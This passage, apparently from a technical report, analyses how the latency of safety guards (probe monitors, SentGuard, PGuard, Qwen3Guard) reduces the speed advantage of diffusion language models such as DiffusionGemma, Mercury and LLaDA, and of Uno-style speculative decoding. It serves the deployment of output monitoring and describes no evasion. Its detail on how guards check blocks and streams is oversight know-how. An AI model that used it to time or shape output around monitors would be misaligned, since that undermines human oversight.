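On school mathematics, DiffusionGemma has the largest lead without a guard, but a 176-millisecond guard removes more than half of it, because the check takes longer than generating the answer. On the AIME problems, the same guard makes almost no difference.

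Below a certain length, the parallel model is slower even without a guard. A denoising step takes 13.56 milliseconds however much of the block the answer fills, while Gemma 4 takes 4.9 milliseconds per token. If a short answer needs n denoising steps, the two models finish together when the answer has

(13.56 × n + G) ÷ 4.9 tokens

with G in milliseconds. At eight steps, about the average on school mathematics without reasoning, the break-even length is 22 tokens with no guard, 32 with a 50-millisecond guard, 58 with a 176-millisecond guard and 124 with a 500-millisecond guard. A chatbot that mostly gives one-sentence replies would gain little or nothing from a parallel model.

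Tool calls are often this short, but with a tool call the service has to hold back the command from either model until the guard approves it. If a command has 70 tokens and DiffusionGemma needs 12 steps to write it, DiffusionGemma finishes in 163 milliseconds and Gemma 4 in 343, a speed-up of 2.1. Including the wait for the guard, the speed-up falls to 1.8 with a 50-millisecond guard and 1.5 with a 176-millisecond one.

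### Measured guard latencies

Published guard latencies range from less than a millisecond to about a tenth of a second, and the fastest guards are probes. The monitor by Liu and colleagues finished within 8 milliseconds of the end of generation, while a recurrent network that processed every step took 308 to 349 milliseconds in the same tests.

These times come from a run over 1,725 prompts and probably cover the whole set, not one prompt. The recurrent network needs about 163 million arithmetic operations per prompt, which a data-centre chip can do in a small fraction of 300 milliseconds. The monitor's arithmetic for a single prompt would then take even less time, though launching any work on the chip takes some minimum time.

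*PGuard* has no separate latency, because its probe runs inside the generating model's own passes. In tests on an autoregressive Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, it reduced the output rate by 0.8% to 2.3%, depending on the version and the length of the prompt. The tests used Nvidia L20Z chips, eight simultaneous requests and 512 tokens of output. Most of the work in reaching these figures went into scheduling. Before optimisation, the version with running averages slowed the three models tested by 4.6% to 5.3%, because the chip launched many tiny operations and the host computer delayed the next pass while it collected scores. Optimisation reduced the slowdown to between 1.5% and 2.0%.

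If a probe slowed DiffusionGemma by 2.3%, a block would take 180 milliseconds instead of 176, and the speed-up would fall from 7.1 times to 7.0 times. This estimate needs testing because PGuard is designed for one new token per pass.

Text guards take longer. SentGuard's four-billion-parameter guard averages 36 milliseconds on answers of about 160 tokens. The table lists this with the other figures, including Microsoft's for a checkpoint in its Foundry platform.

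| Guard | Latency | Speed-up over streamed Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe monitor, small neural network | under 1 ms | 7.1× |
| Probe monitor, attention version | 5–8 ms | 6.8–6.9× |
| SentGuard | 36 ms | 5.9× |
| Microsoft's Foundry checkpoint | 50–100 ms | 4.5–5.6× |

All four latencies are well below DiffusionGemma's block time, so an operator who runs the guard while the model generates the next block would add the guard's latency only once to a long answer. However, the table's figures come from different hardware and text lengths, and a 256-token block is longer than the pieces SentGuard usually judges.

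The delay a guard adds may depend more on how it outputs its classification than on how much text it reads. DiffusionGemma's denoising step, which processes 256 tokens in 13.56 milliseconds with about four billion parameters in use, gives a rough estimate of reading time. A guard of similar size that classifies in a single pass, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does, might take about as long. The full-text version described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* instead generates text giving a severity level, a category of harm and whether the answer is a refusal. If that text were 15 tokens long, generating it at Gemma 4's speed would take about 75 milliseconds, in addition to reading time. An operator who needs only the severity level could stop the guard after the first few tokens.

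### Mercury and the other parallel models

The calculations so far apply to one model on one chip. For Mercury, even the basic speed is uncertain. Inception announced a speed of more than 1,000 tokens per second for Mercury 3, and Liu and colleagues cite Inception for 1,009 from Mercury 2. The DiffusionGemma Team measured Mercury 2 through its public interface and estimated 600 tokens per second with high reasoning effort and 547 with medium.

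Sahoo and colleagues cite a third figure for Mercury 2, 1,154 tokens per second, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. They treat it as the total for ten simultaneous requests, but each request would then get only about 115 tokens per second, which is hard to reconcile with the DiffusionGemma Team's estimate. The figure is more likely the speed of a single request. If so, when Sahoo and colleagues claim that Uno has 4.6 times Mercury 2's throughput, they are comparing Uno's total for many users with Mercury 2's speed for one.

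Inception has not said how long Mercury's blocks are, so the formulas can't give its speed-up. At 1,000 tokens per second, a 256-token block would take 256 milliseconds and a 16-token block would take 16. A guard that checked each 16-token block separately would fall far behind. A customer who runs a guard on their own server gets the overlap automatically, because Mercury keeps sending text while the guard is running. If the guard runs on another company's server, the network round trip adds to G.

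The two open alternatives are slower. In the DiffusionGemma Team's tests, LLaDA 2.1 Flash wrote 375 tokens per second on eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are newer than the H100. At that speed, a 32-token block takes 85 milliseconds. If the model paused for a 50-millisecond guard check after every block, its speed would fall to about 237 tokens per second. Checking eight blocks per call would keep the speed at about 349 tokens per second, but the user would wait 0.73 seconds for the first text instead of 0.14.

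Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter Nemotron diffusion model generated 49 tokens per second on an H100 in its pure diffusion mode, a quarter of Gemma 4's speed. Part of the gap is because Nemotron ran at 16-bit precision and Gemma 4 at 8-bit, which can be up to twice as fast. Even at double its speed, Nemotron would be slower than Gemma 4, so it would have no speed advantage for a filter to reduce.

### Many requests at once

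Timing one request at a time favours diffusion models, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests. A single autoregressive request leaves some of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Serving many such requests together puts those units to use, so DiffusionGemma has less to gain.

In the DiffusionGemma Team's measurements, the autoregressive models began to produce more total tokens per second than DiffusionGemma at about 32 simultaneous requests. The team had tuned DiffusionGemma only for single requests and expects better results under load, for example by choosing each token from only the most probable candidates. Sahoo and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that DiffusionGemma and Nemotron both fall behind the autoregressive models they came from at large batch sizes, and argue that agents often make many calls at once even for a single user. The DiffusionGemma Team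 argues that agents also have long contexts, which make autoregressive decoding spend more time moving cached data, and that DiffusionGemma moves this data less often. The team has not tested this under realistic traffic.

Once a parallel model and an autoregressive model take equally long to write the same text, screening makes the parallel model slightly slower for the user than a screened autoregressive stream, because the user must also wait for the guard to check each block. But a guard with enough hardware of its own takes the same time under load, while each block takes longer to write, so the guard accounts for a smaller share of the wait. Suppose that under moderate load the parallel model writes a block in 0.5 seconds and Gemma 4 needs 1 second for the same text. A 50-millisecond guard then reduces the speed-up from 2.0 to 1.8, a loss of 9%, compared with 22% for a single request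 on an idle chip.

Screening whole blocks also takes fewer guard calls. Gemma 4 writes about 20 ten-token pieces per second, while DiffusionGemma generates text seven times as fast but writes fewer than six blocks per second. At 36 milliseconds per call and without batching, one SentGuard server could keep up with one Gemma 4 stream or four DiffusionGemma streams. Each call would take somewhat longer for a whole block, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

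If the guard shares a chip with the model, the two take turns or slow each other down, so an answer of K blocks takes roughly K × (D + G) whether or not the service overlaps them. *PGuard* reports that, on a fully loaded chip, adding a second large model as a guard raised the serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the generating model alone, while PGuard's recurrent version raised it to 1.036 times. An operator with one busy chip therefore has a strong reason to use a probe or move the text guard to other hardware.

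### Uno: faster text without blocks

Sahoo and colleagues propose a way to get some of the speed of diffusion without changing how text becomes final. Their Uno models are ordinary autoregressive models with small additional weights, called adapters. The researchers freeze the original weights and train the adapters to write several tokens at once by diffusion.

Uno uses two passes per round. In the first, the adapters draft a short block from random tokens in a single denoising step. In the second, the original weights check the draft, keep every token before the first one that fails, and replace that one. This is a form of speculative decoding, except that the drafting and checking models share most of their weights. The first drafted token comes from the original weights and always passes, so every round yields at least two tokens. With a block of B tokens, a round yields at most B + 1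 tokens, or (B + 1) ÷ 2 per pass.

The check leaves every possible answer exactly as likely as it was under the original model, which Sahoo and colleagues call lossless. DiffusionGemma's conversion, by contrast, changed Gemma 4's weights and lowered its scores on most benchmarks.

Uno's speed-up is much smaller than DiffusionGemma's, but it persists under heavy load. Sahoo and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Uno model and timed it on an H200, a chip with more memory than the H100, with 1,024 tokens of input and 8,192 of output. It ran about 2.2 times as fast as its base model with one request and 1.5 times as fast with 64, the most that the base model could handle on that chip. The paper's summary gives the speed-up as "over 2×" at all batch sizes, which doesn't match its figure for 64. Across all its tests, the paper reports speed-ups of up to three times. *K2-Horizon* (2026),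 which describes a family of open models that use Uno, reports speed-ups for a version built on Qwen3-8B of 2.5 times with one request and 1.6 times with the largest batch.

The best block length depends on the load. With a single request, the chip has spare capacity, so Uno drafts 16 tokens and checks many continuations at once. When the chip is busy, Uno drafts only four tokens and checks one continuation.

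For a filter, Uno's text is ordinary autoregressive text that arrives in bursts. Tokens that pass the check are final and come in order, and the service never releases the drafts that follow them. Existing streaming classifiers should therefore work without retraining, and operators should be able to keep thresholds tuned on the base model because the answers have the same distribution. Even a probe like PGuard should work, because the checking pass uses the original weights and computes the same activations for accepted tokens as the base model would. The probe would have to ignore rejected tokens, and a version with memory would have to update that memory only after the check. These conclusions follow from the design, and Sahoo and colleagues did not test a filter.

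A screened parallel model may not be much faster than a streamed Uno-style model. Suppose Uno-style adapters sped up Gemma 4 by a factor of 2.2, to about 449 tokens per second. It would write 256 tokens in 0.57 seconds, and a streaming classifier could check them as they were written. DiffusionGemma with block screening would be 2.5 times as fast as the sped-up Gemma 4 with a 50-millisecond guard and 1.6 times as fast with a 176-millisecond guard. With a 500-millisecond guard, it would be slower.

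The faster stream also leaves the classifier less time to check each piece. At 449 tokens per second, the model would write ten tokens in 22 milliseconds, but SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds. To keep up, the service would have to check pieces of at least 17 tokens, about a fifteenth of a DiffusionGemma block.
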